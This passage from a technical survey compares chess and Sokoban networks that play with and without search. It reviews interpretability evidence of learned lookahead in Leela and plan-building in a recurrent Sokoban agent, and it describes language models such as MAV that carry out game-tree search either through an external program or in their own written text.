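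*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) repeats the common claim that searchless networks have reached grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" because the evidence comes from online games, mostly at fast time limits. Nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments, where players have time to calculate.

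### What "without search" includes

A value-only agent uses the rules of chess to generate the position after each legal move, then compares the network's evaluations of those positions. This is decision-time planning one move deep, with the rules as the world model. Monroe and Chalmers describe this method as emulating a search of depth 1. It is similar to how the delivery robot looked one corridor ahead and relied on stored values after that.

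That one move of lookahead accounts for 215 of the 693 points between AlphaZero's policy network and its 400-simulation search, and 126 of the 566 points for Leela. But part of the gain may come from using the network's value estimates, which may be more accurate than its move probabilities.

The ChessBench transformer is a borderline case. It receives the current position and a move, so it has to account for the move's effects without seeing the next position. But it depends on the rules of chess for a list of legal moves. Without that list, its top choice would almost always be illegal, because it was trained on Stockfish's values, which covered only legal moves.

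Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that evaluates the position after each move, as the value-only agents do. With equal numbers of training examples, the two versions were within 12 points of each other, less than the margin of error, so using the rules to compute the next position made little difference in these small networks. Both versions were about 250 points stronger than a third network, which had learned only to reproduce Stockfish's best move. This may be mainly because the third network's training data didn't include how good the other moves were.

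In its games on Lichess, the transformer had two kinds of help. The program checked whether the next move would cause a draw by repetition, which the network could not detect because its input does not include earlier moves. When the top five moves all had predicted win percentages above 99%, Stockfish chose among them. The network's output does not distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five, since both fall into the highest bin. The network also keeps no record of its earlier plans, so it might alternate between two winning plans without completing either. A search avoids this problem if it finds which line reaches checkmate first.

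Playing without a tree search does not always save time. On one processor, Leela's policy network chose a move in 4.3 milliseconds, but value-only play took 117 milliseconds because the program evaluated the legal moves one after another. A search with 400 simulations took 116 milliseconds and played 440 Elo points better than value-only play.

### The Leela team's reply and Chessformer

In response to an early version of the ChessBench study, Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) tested Leela's networks on 1,000 difficult Lichess puzzles using the study's value-only method. The newest networks solved considerably more puzzles than DeepMind's largest transformer. One of them, BT4, did better than the transformer even when it played its most probable move after a single evaluation. Leela's developers took DeepMind's scores from the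 published study instead of testing its network on the same puzzles, so small differences would not mean much. Ruoss and colleagues now acknowledge that Leela's networks are stronger without search, and point out that playing strength is the Leela project's main goal.

Older Leela networks, like AlphaZero's, were convolutional. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that each square in such a network combines information from its neighbors, layer by layer. This makes it hard for the network to recognize connections between distant squares, which often matter in chess because queens, rooks and bishops can cross the board in one move.

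Chessformer, a transformer design for chess, connects all 64 squares directly. The version in *Chessformer*, by Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), also adjusts the strength of these connections to the position, so it can, for example, link a rook more strongly to the squares a rook's move away. It learned from games that an earlier Leela network played against itself, searching 600 positions per move, so it too is distilled from search.

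The main Chessformer network rated 2,374 with its policy alone and 2,466 with value-only play, in a tournament that again set the largest ChessBench transformer at 2,299. The policy needed about 1/56 as much computation per move as the ChessBench transformer. Each rating has a margin of error of about 37 points, so the policy's 75-point lead is less certain than its saving in computation.

### Separating training data, architecture and search

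Chessformer outperforms the ChessBench transformer, but the two networks also had different training data and learned to predict different things, so the lead does not show that Chessformer's architecture is better. Comparisons that change fewer things at once are more informative. The table below mixes rating scales and includes one result from Go, so the effect sizes can't be compared closely.

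| Change | Kept the same | Effect on rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chessformer's position-dependent connections instead of a standard position encoding | training data, approximate network size | +83 |
| a residual network instead of an older convolutional design, in Go | training data, search method | over +600 |
| predicting the value of each move instead of the best move | network size, number of training examples | +252 |
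| further training of Chessformer on puzzles alone | architecture, starting weights | −258 |

Architecture matters, though Chessformer's encoding was tested only in networks of about 4 million parameters. Training data can matter just as much. When Ruoss and colleagues sampled positions by how often they occur in real games, instead of sampling all distinct positions equally, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. In Go, Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting training.

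Monroe and colleagues found that Chessformer networks became almost equally strong whether their training games came from a convolutional teacher or another Chessformer. They infer that the teacher's strength matters far more than its architecture. The ChessBench test with slower Stockfish searches suggests a limit to how much the teacher's strength matters, at least for a small student.

The effect of search is easiest to isolate, because the same network can be tested with and without it. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one network was rated 1,658 when it played directly from its policy and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches added only 137 points. A much smaller network, distilled from the first, was rated 2,697 with 10,000 searches and 2,873 with 100,000. Even with 100,000 searches, it was weaker than the larger network with 10,000,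 which was rated about 3,114.

Search can still reduce the difference in strength between networks. Chessformer's policy was 278 points stronger than that of an older convolutional Leela network of similar size. In the complete Leela engine, with search, Monroe and colleagues report an advantage of over 100 points. The figures come from different tournaments, but search could plausibly correct some of the weaker network's mistakes. Leela engines that used Chessformer also beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

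### What imitating a search leaves out

Miłosz and colleagues identify two reasons why copying a search may be the wrong way to train a network that will play without one. First, the best move for a player who searches may be too difficult for one who doesn't. For example, suppose a sacrifice wins only if the next four moves are all correct. A search can find them, but a network that gets each one right 80% of the time will win only 41% of the games. That network would do better with a quiet move that wins 60%. Second, the training games came from strong play with search, whereas a network on its own makes more mistakes and reaches positions that those games seldom contain. MuZero's value function had a similar weakness after bad moves.

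To correct both problems, they trained the released Chessformer network further on games it played against itself without search. In the best of many configurations, its rating rose by 17 points, with a margin of error of 8, after about 2,000 training steps. The true gain may be smaller, since this was the best result of many. Longer training might achieve more, but so far these mismatches explain little of the hundreds of points that search adds.

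The puzzle results show where the unmodified network struggles. It had to find forced checkmates of different lengths and passed only if, after every move, it could still force checkmate in the remaining number of moves. A checkmate in five becomes a checkmate in four after the first correct move, so dividing each success rate by the one for the next shorter length gives a rough estimate of how often the first move is correct.

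| Moves to checkmate | Solved completely | Estimated accuracy of the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

Longer puzzles give the network more chances to go wrong, and the first move also becomes harder to find as the checkmate gets further away. The estimate assumes that positions reached in long puzzles are about as hard as those in shorter ones, which may not be quite true.

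Miłosz and colleagues found that when the network failed a puzzle, the winning move was its second choice 71% of the time. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines how other moves come to outrank such winning moves inside a related network. Even a short search guided by the network would usually consider its second choice. The extra training helped mainly with these near misses and recovered none of the solutions to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%.

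However, solving puzzles and playing well are different skills. Training Chessformer on puzzles alone raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its playing strength by 258 points. The largest ChessBench transformer nearly matched AlphaZero's full search on puzzles, 95.4% to 95.6%, but was 171 points behind it in the tournament. The puzzle result is therefore weak evidence that the transformer had learned an equally good search.

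Ruoss and colleagues also tested their smallest transformer on Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on each player's back row at the start. Its rating against bots was 1,539, compared with 2,054 in ordinary chess, though the two ratings are only roughly comparable because Lichess rates the variant separately. A search could use almost the same rules in both games, but the transformer learned its values from ordinary games. A search that relied on those values would also play worse, and the experiment did not test how much strength search could recover.

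## Planning found inside networks built without a planner

A chess rating measures how well a network plays without search, but not how it chooses its moves. The network might store answers to familiar kinds of positions, or do some lookahead internally as it processes the board. To tell these apart, researchers have to examine and alter the network's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next.

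Two networks have received most of this attention. One is Leela Chess Zero's policy network, which learned from the searches of an earlier Leela network. The other is an agent for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which learned from rewards without a planner to copy.

### Three methods for looking inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Each of the board's 64 squares has its own activations in every layer, so researchers can test what the network stores at a particular square.

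In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move to h4 while it is still choosing the knight's move. Here, h4 is the follow-up square, the square the player will move to on the turn after this one.

Activation patching tests whether the network depends on the information at a square. Researchers run the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board that has a different best move, such as one with a piece moved. They then rerun the original puzzle, replacing the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the winning move becomes much less likely, the network was using information held at that square. Jenner and colleagues chose alterations that had a large effect on Leela but little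 effect on a weaker Leela network, so that the test would pick out more than simple rules of thumb.

Attention ablation blocks what one square receives from another in a single attention head by setting one attention weight to zero. Each head in Leela, a transformer, has a 64 × 64 table of these weights, which control how much information each square receives from every other. The network has 360 heads and therefore about 1.5 million such weights.

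Probing trains a small model to read a fact from the activations. To predict the follow-up square, Jenner and colleagues gave every square y a score:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_g)

Here h_y stands for the activations at y, h_g for those at the square of the winning move (g6 in the example), and U and V are learned matrices. The probe picks the square with the highest score. Because a probe might compute the answer itself, the researchers also trained probes on a copy of Leela with random weights.

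### What Leela represents before it moves

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network did not. They measured the effect of each change on the log odds of the winning move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability.

Patching the follow-up square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the winning move, lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

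One attention head, L12H12, often moves information from the follow-up square to the square of the winning move (from h4 to g6 in the example). In 30% of puzzles, the weight for this route was the largest of the head's 4,096. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

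Another 78 heads link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. Jenner and colleagues blocked information from leaving the follow-up square through the heads for the piece that would move there, such as the rook heads at h4. In 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, which suggests that the network uses the matching heads to compute what the piece could do from its future square.

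The probe predicted the follow-up square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the random network. This alone would be weak evidence, because every puzzle had a single best line and Leela had already solved it. Patching and ablation add evidence that the network uses the information. But the researchers selected puzzles where lookahead was especially likely, so the results do not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, whereas a search compares several.

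### How far the lookahead extends

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer solutions and found traces of lookahead up to the seventh move, which is the player's fourth because the count includes both players' moves. The probes were less accurate for moves further ahead. For the seventh move, accuracy was low but still better than with a random network. Leela's policy network makes a single pass through its 15 layers, so it cannot look further ahead by running longer, as a tree search can.

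The mechanism also depends on the type of position. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved, as in the knight sacrifice, and especially when the line ends in checkmate. This pattern occurs in 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues kept, compared with 47% of those they started with. Cruz found that patching any single head had little effect when the opponent replied on a different square.

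Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. One would expect this if the network compares the two lines, although the effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single solution.

Cruz acknowledges that these experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network might have learned "sacrifice, capture, checkmate" as a single pattern, and disturbing any square in the pattern could keep the network from recognizing it. L12H12 responds to the same pattern when it occurs later in the line, so the network probably did not memorize each position separately. It could still have learned one general pattern that applies at several points in a game.

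### Correct solutions that Leela does not play

A network can find a move by lookahead and still play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same Leela network with a method called the logit lens, which shows what the network would choose if its remaining layers added nothing. They extracted a policy after each layer and had these policies play one another:

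| Layers used | Tournament rating |
|---|---|
| none (input only) | 351 |
| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1,082 |
| 13 | 1,356 |
| 14 | 1,670 |
| all 15 | 2,268 |

Later layers made the network stronger overall but also discarded some correct solutions. Using criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 in which the right move was the top choice after an earlier layer but not in the final output. Of the discarded solutions, 87% involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of these cases the network instead played a quiet move, one without an immediate threat or capture.

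Lookahead still operated in these puzzles. Patching the follow-up square had an unusually large effect, and the probe predicted that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Setting the single L12H12 weight to zero again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases.

However, lookahead may not explain every correct choice in the earlier layers. In some of the puzzles where patching showed lookahead, the right move was still ranked first after 14 layers. Setting the L12H12 weight to zero changed that ranking in only 30% of these puzzles. In the rest, the network may have used other routes between squares, or simpler preferences for checks and captures may have been enough.

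The training objective does not seem to be at fault. Sandmann and colleagues searched these positions with the method that produces Leela's training targets, and the correct move received an average of 93% of the visits. Training on the positions would therefore have rewarded the correct move, but they probably never came up in training.

To look for another cause, the researchers measured what kind of move each layer favored, using hand-written evaluation terms from an old version of Stockfish. Early and middle layers favored attacking moves, while later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers then steered the network away from safe play by shifting the activations just before the final layer in the direction that gives less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They calculated this direction from ordinary positions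 instead of puzzles. The altered network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but steering did more than recover discarded solutions, since it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in a general set of 10,000 that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions are often attacking moves, so any push toward attack will find some of them. The same change solved 519 additional puzzles but failed on 129 that the network had previously solved. The final layer also adds about 600 rating points in ordinary play.

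Finding an algorithm inside a network is therefore not enough to predict the network's behavior. A researcher who assumed that lookahead decides Leela's moves would expect sacrifices that the network does not play. Someone who saw only that the network did not play them might wrongly conclude that it could not find them. The delivery robot always follows the route that its lookahead ranks highest, but lookahead is only one influence on the choice in Leela's policy network, so predicting its output also requires knowing how strong the other influences are and when they outweigh lookahead.

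### A Sokoban agent trained without a world model

Leela may have learned to look ahead because it was copying a tree search. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues asked whether planning could develop without a search to copy. They used model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a policy and a value function on rewards but has no component designed to predict the next state.

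Their agent, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from one time step to the next. The memory is laid out like the Sokoban board, with a set of numbers for each square, and each layer updates a square using that square and its neighbors. The most-studied version has three layers and runs through them three times before each action, with each run called a tick. Because the memory persists, the agent can continue a calculation over several actions, which Leela's policy network cannot do.

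The Sokoban levels had four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid. After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of the test levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and I2A, an agent that simulates possible futures with a world model, solved 84%. (I2A had originally reached 90% under somewhat different training conditions.)

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior. They expected a planning agent to handle new layouts, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to compute. To give DRC more time, researchers keep the board fixed and repeatedly show the network the same observation before it acts. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six of these "thinking steps" raise the success rate by 4.7%. In levels that the agent could solve only with this extra time, it otherwise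 pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

The trained agent also gains time by pacing. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. Giving it six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. This suggests that most of the circles give the agent time to compute.

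*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) found a similar use of time in smaller recurrent agents. A four-layer agent started with more complete plans than a two-layer agent, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few steps.

### The plan in the agent's memory

Extra computing time could also help a network that doesn't plan, so behavior alone doesn't show whether a network is planning. Bush and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

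They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to either. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square and had 160 parameters, too few to solve a level. These probes did far better than similar ones given the board itself.

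Together, the predictions for all the squares form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. The delivery robot's two methods, lookahead from S and calculation from the far end, would also build routes from both ends if they ran together. In some levels, the network first formed a direct route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it switched a box to a different target. Over five thinking steps (15 ticks), the routes became steadily better predictions of what the agent would do.

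To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short and a long route. They edited the agent's memory so that the squares on the short route were marked "never" and a square on the long route was marked with the direction to take. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels. In the first layer, the box intervention worked in only 56.2% of levels, compared with 31.5% for random changes.

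Bush and colleagues also examined the agent at different points in training and found that it began to benefit reliably from thinking steps only once its internal routes were well formed. This links those routes to the behavior that first suggested the agent was planning.

### Probes that predict more than they control

A probe can detect information that accompanies a plan but isn't part of it. Suppose a network records which box is closest to the agent, and the agent usually pushes that box next. A probe could use this record to predict the next push even if the network never uses the record to choose an action. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested for this by comparing how well their probes predicted the agent's behavior against how often altering the probed information changed its actions.

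They used hard standard levels instead of specially designed ones. The F1 score in the table measures prediction and accounts for both false alarms and misses; 100% is perfect. In the last column, an intervention counts as successful if it could produce any of the possible alternative actions without making the level obviously unsolvable.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect on actions | Best-case effect |
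|---|---|---|---|
| direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| direction of agent's moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The objection therefore applies to most of these probes. The next-box probe predicts fairly well, but changing the information it reads rarely changes what the agent does. By contrast, the box-direction probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened, and interventions based on it often worked.

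Even these interventions gave the researchers only partial control. When they stopped forcing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. They had altered the agent's memory only one square at a time, so the rest of it still contained the original plan.

### How the network extends and revises a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan directly from the network's memory, without probes. The network's three layers have 96 channels, each storing one number for every square. The researchers labeled 59 of them path channels. A high value for a square in a "push right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will later move right. Some channels hold moves for the near future and others hold later ones, so the network can store plans for two boxes that will cross the same square in different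 directions.

Erasing the memory in the path channels at each step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The difference in the number of channels therefore doesn't explain why erasing the path channels had a larger effect.

Changing the path channels also influenced the agent's actions more reliably than changing what the probes had found. The success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's moves and from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes, though the second gain is within the margin of error. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes had combined the path channels with others that only correlated with the plan.

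The weights between the channels show how the network builds a route:

1. **Start.** The network marks possible pushes next to boxes and targets.
2. **Extension.** A small grid of weights, called a plan extension kernel, copies a "push right" value one square to the right. A matching kernel extends routes backward from the targets. Weaker kernels add turns, so a route tends to continue straight while it can.
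3. **Revision.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the route and erase its last few steps, making room for an alternative.
4. **Selection.** If two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one remains.

Suppose each end of a route grows by two squares per tick. An 8-square route would take two ticks to complete and a 12-square route three. If the routes grew only from the box, they would take four and six ticks. The shorter route connects first and can suppress the longer one. The real network also favors short routes because they connect sooner. Its path channels do not record a penalty for each step, even though training penalized every move.

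The network contains part of a world model, because the extension kernels store where a push will move a box. It is less clear whether the network searches. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues define search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They found no representation of a plan's value and tentatively concluded that DRC does not search in this sense. The later study, however, found competing routes and a mechanism for choosing between them. In one level, two equally good routes suppressed each other, and both stayed active when the connections that carried this suppression were removed.

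Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call DRC a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety research for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The term is reasonable if competition between routes counts as optimization. But the network scores routes only indirectly, by whether they connect and which connects first, so it is a much more limited optimizer than a planner that can maximize any reward it is given.

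The main channel analysis covers one trained network. The researchers also found extension kernels and mutual suppression in four other networks that they trained independently, so these mechanisms are not peculiar to one training run.

### What works outside the training levels

The mechanism works on Sokoban levels very different from those used in training. Bush and colleagues show that the agent can plan on levels with extra boxes and targets, and that it changes its plans when walls appear or disappear. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards by replacing its output layers, which accept only a 10×10 grid, with probes. It then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. It could follow simple zigzag corridors on boards up to 15×15 but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had.

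Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to help extend this range. When they multiplied the plan extension kernels by 1.4, the network could maintain longer routes and solved a 40×40 level. This is stronger evidence for their explanation than a successful prediction would be, because they improved the agent by changing the part they believed built its plans.

None of these tests changed the basic rules of movement. If boxes slid until they hit a wall, the rule stored in the extension kernels would be wrong. After such a change, the delivery robot's lookahead would need only a new list of corridors. DRC has no separate list, so correcting its world model would mean changing the same weights that build its plans.

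Leela's mechanism is also specialized. Many of the network's attention heads follow the moves of particular chess pieces, and its input already indicates which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move. A piece that moved in a new way would have no matching head, so lookahead that depends on these heads would probably fail until the network learned one.

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* tested another chess network on unfamiliar positions, without examining its internal mechanism. This transformer learned to predict Stockfish's best moves from data that excluded boards with extra pieces, such as three white queens. It chose Stockfish's top move in 67.7% of puzzles with such unusual material and 70.5% of ordinary puzzles.

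On more extreme boards, with up to 15 white knights and four white rooks, 90% of the network's moves were still legal, but only 14% were among Stockfish's ten best. So the network's knowledge of how pieces move carried over much better than its ability to choose good moves. The network also adapted less well to Fischer random chess than engines that search.

Guez and colleagues trained separate DRC agents to play several other puzzles and Atari games. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a DRC agent trained on Minipacman and in a Sokoban agent without recurrence, so the DRC design is not essential. Each network learned only one game, so these results show that planning can develop more than once, but not that a planner from one game would work in another.

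## Language models that search board games in text

Leela's policy network and the Sokoban agent look ahead in their activations, so researchers can detect the lookahead only with probes and interventions. A language model can instead look ahead by writing down the moves and positions it considers. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to add search to one transformer. In external search, an ordinary program runs MCTS and calls the transformer at each new position. In internal search, the transformer writes out the whole search.

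### One transformer for rules, values and moves

The transformer, called MAV (multi-action-value model), has 2.7 billion parameters. It has the architecture of Google's Gemini language models, but it started from random weights and learned only from text records of chess, Fischer random chess, Connect Four and Hex. The term "language model" therefore fits its design better than its training, and it cannot hold a conversation.

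Each training example starts with a header that names the game and specifies the outputs. The examples vary, but a full one has these parts:

1. The input gives a position, with a separate token (a unit of text) for each square, and a move.
2. The model writes the position after that move.
3. It lists legal moves in the new position with an estimated chance of winning for each, or gives the result if the game is over.
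4. It names the best move.

MAV is a world model when it writes the next position, a value function when it values the moves, and a policy when it names the best move. It also produces its own list of legal moves, whereas the chess networks that play without search depended on a program for that list.

Game engines supplied the values. For ordinary chess, Stockfish evaluated 54.3 billion moves in 3.1 billion positions, over three times as many moves as in ChessBench. Connect Four had only 22 million positions. As in ChessBench, the model predicts a probability for each of several ranges of values, called bins. MAV uses 64 bins. The program can score a move by its most likely bin or by the average over all bins, weighted by probability. For example, suppose one move is certain to have a value of 50%, while another has a 60% chance of a value of 50% and a 40% chance of a value of 90%. The most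 likely value is 50% for both, but the averages are 50% and 66%. Averaging made MAV about 50 rating points stronger in chess.

MAV applied the rules of chess very reliably. On chess puzzles, it predicted the next position correctly 100% of the time, after rounding, and chose legal moves 99.9% of the time. Both figures were 99.6% on randomly generated boards, some of which could not arise in a legal game. The test on random boards did not measure move quality, which was the earlier chess transformer's weakness on boards with unusual material.

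### A programmed search around the transformer

External search works much like MuZero's. Each simulation calls the transformer at most once, with a position and a move, and gets back the next position, its legal moves and their values. The value of the best move becomes the value of the position. The same output determines the prior:

P(a) = 0.95 · e^(Q(a)/τ) / Σ e^(Q(b)/τ) + 0.05 / L

Here Q is a move's estimated chance of winning, L is the number of legal moves, and the sum covers the five best moves. The first term is zero for any other move. With τ at its tuned value of 0.1, the first term is 2.7 times as large for a move valued at 60% as for one valued at 50%. In a position with 30 legal moves, a move outside the top five has a prior of 0.17%. The program is separate from the transformer, but the transformer's values determine where it searches.

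If the transformer's output does not fit the required format, the program avoids that position from then on. This check would miss an output that has the right format but the wrong board.

In the ratings below, a basic MCTS with random playouts is set to 0 in each game, so only ratings in the same column are comparable.

| Agent | Chess | Fischer random chess | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
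| MAV alone, most likely value | 1,317 | 1,213 | 98 | 713 |
| MAV alone, average value | 1,367 | 1,278 | – | – |
| MAV with 100 simulations | 1,435 | 1,377 | 342 | 884 |
| MAV with 250 simulations | 1,542 | 1,432 | 428 | 1,002 |
| MAV with 500 simulations | 1,592 | 1,506 | 445 | 1,048 |
| MAV with 1,000 simulations | 1,633 | 1,561 | 499 | – |
| MAV with 2,000 simulations | 1,707 | 1,602 | – | – |
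| Stockfish, highest level tested | 1,990 | 2,053 | – | – |

In chess, 100 simulations added 68 points and 2,000 added 340. The gains in Connect Four and Hex look larger for the same number of simulations, but the baseline MAV there used the most likely value, while the searches used the average. Part of those gains probably comes from the better scoring rather than from search. Search still clearly matters in Connect Four, where MAV alone would score only about 64% against the basic MCTS.

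Schultz and colleagues describe the chess results as grandmaster level. On a scale based on computer blitz ratings, MAV's rating rose from 2,923 to 3,209 with 2,000 simulations. But those searches averaged 12 minutes per move, while Stockfish had two seconds. The researchers caution that their agents could not play at blitz speed.

In Hex, the program used the actual rules during search because MAV had not learned to track the board well enough in training. The planner could therefore take its predictions from another source and still use MAV's values. No game was tested both ways, so the results do not show how much strength the search loses by relying on MAV's predictions instead of the actual rules.

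### A search written by the transformer

Internal search builds on *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which trained a language model on written searches for Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. To make 27 from 2, 3 and 7, a written search might multiply 2 by 3, find that 6 and 7 cannot make 27, go back, add 2 and 7, and multiply the result by 3. An ordinary worked solution would include only the last two steps. Training on complete searches, including mistakes, raised accuracy by 25% compared with training on the best solutions alone.

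Written searches quickly become long. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains that an exhaustive search can exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. Stream of Search therefore used rules of thumb to shorten its training searches, which somewhat reduced performance.

Schultz and colleagues applied the idea to chess by training MAV further on a mixture of 60% ordinary examples and 40% written search trees. The trees follow minimax, in which each player picks the move that is best for them, and their values come from Stockfish. The prompt sets the breadth (the number of moves to explore from each position) and the depth (how many moves ahead to go before listing values).

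In one published example, the breadth is 3 and the depth is 1. MAV's initial list ranks a move to d6 first, but the written search finds that a capture on g6 is the only winning move. The percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Move | Initial estimate | Opponent's chance after the best reply | Estimate after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| to d6 | 58% | 55% | 45% |
| capture on g6 | 54% | 15% | 85% |
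| third candidate | 50% | 52% | 48% |

The model first writes its values for the current position and takes the best three moves. It writes the board after the move to d6 and lists the opponent's replies. The best reply gives the opponent a 55% chance of winning, which leaves the player 45%. The model then returns to the original position and does the same for the other two moves. It compares 45%, 85% and 48% and chooses the capture, which has the 85% chance. The model writes all of this as one continuous text, with no separate program managing the tree.

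The largest trees in the playing tests had a breadth of 4 and a depth of 2. A full tree contains 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 positions, far fewer than external search can examine. Playing strength increased with tree size, though the study shows this only as a curve of rating against text length. Games ended as soon as one side led by 1,200 centipawns, a win percentage of about 99%. The model had not learned from the written trees to prefer the quickest win, and it sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in winning positions. The ratings therefore measure how well it reaches winning positions, not whether it can finish the game.

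The model wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, but a correctly shaped tree can still contain wrong boards. If each predicted board were correct 99.6% of the time, as they were on the random boards, all 20 predictions in the largest tree would be correct 92% of the time. The model should make fewer errors on ordinary positions.

The link between text length and rating does not prove that the search itself improves the moves. Schultz and colleagues cite evidence that language models can do better on some problems just by producing extra tokens, even meaningless ones. A fair control would have the model write equally long text without a search. Another test would change one value in a written tree and check whether the final move changes accordingly. The d6 example suggests it would, since the model abandoned its first choice after exploring the replies, but this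 is a single position. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the trees implicit in language models' written reasoning and describes their planning as short-sighted.

### A planner in the same weights as the world model

Internal search is decision-time planning learned through distillation. ChessBench trained a network to reproduce the results of Stockfish's searches, whereas internal search trains a model to reproduce the steps of a search. The trained model still has to carry out those steps for each move, so a larger tree takes longer.

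The two versions of MAV partly pass the test of replacing the planner while keeping the model. MCTS and minimax written out in text both use what the transformer learned about chess, so that knowledge is not tied to one planner. But internal search required further training, which changed the weights that store this knowledge. A programmer can revise the external search without affecting the world model. The internal search has no known set of weights to replace, and training that improves it could also alter the model's predictions, though the ordinary examples in the training mixture presumably helped to prevent that.

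External and internal search would respond differently to a change of goal. Suppose the moves of chess stay the same but the player who is checkmated wins. In external search, a programmer could replace every value v with 1 − v. The search would then find ways to force its own checkmate within the tree, although its estimates at the edge would still be based on both players trying to win in the usual way. In internal search, the prompt sets the size of the tree but not the goal. The model learned to prefer ordinary wins, so the new goal would probably require retraining. Schultz and colleagues did not test either kind of search with a changed goal.

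### Unfamiliar games and changed rules

None of MAV's results show that its written search transfers to another game. MAV trained on 1.2 billion Fischer random chess positions, so its strong play in that game does not test transfer either. The largest ChessBench transformer trained only on ordinary chess. Without search, it was 3 points ahead of MAV in ordinary chess and 70 points behind in Fischer random. Even a change limited mainly to the starting position seems to weaken a network that has not trained on it, though the two networks differ in other ways too.

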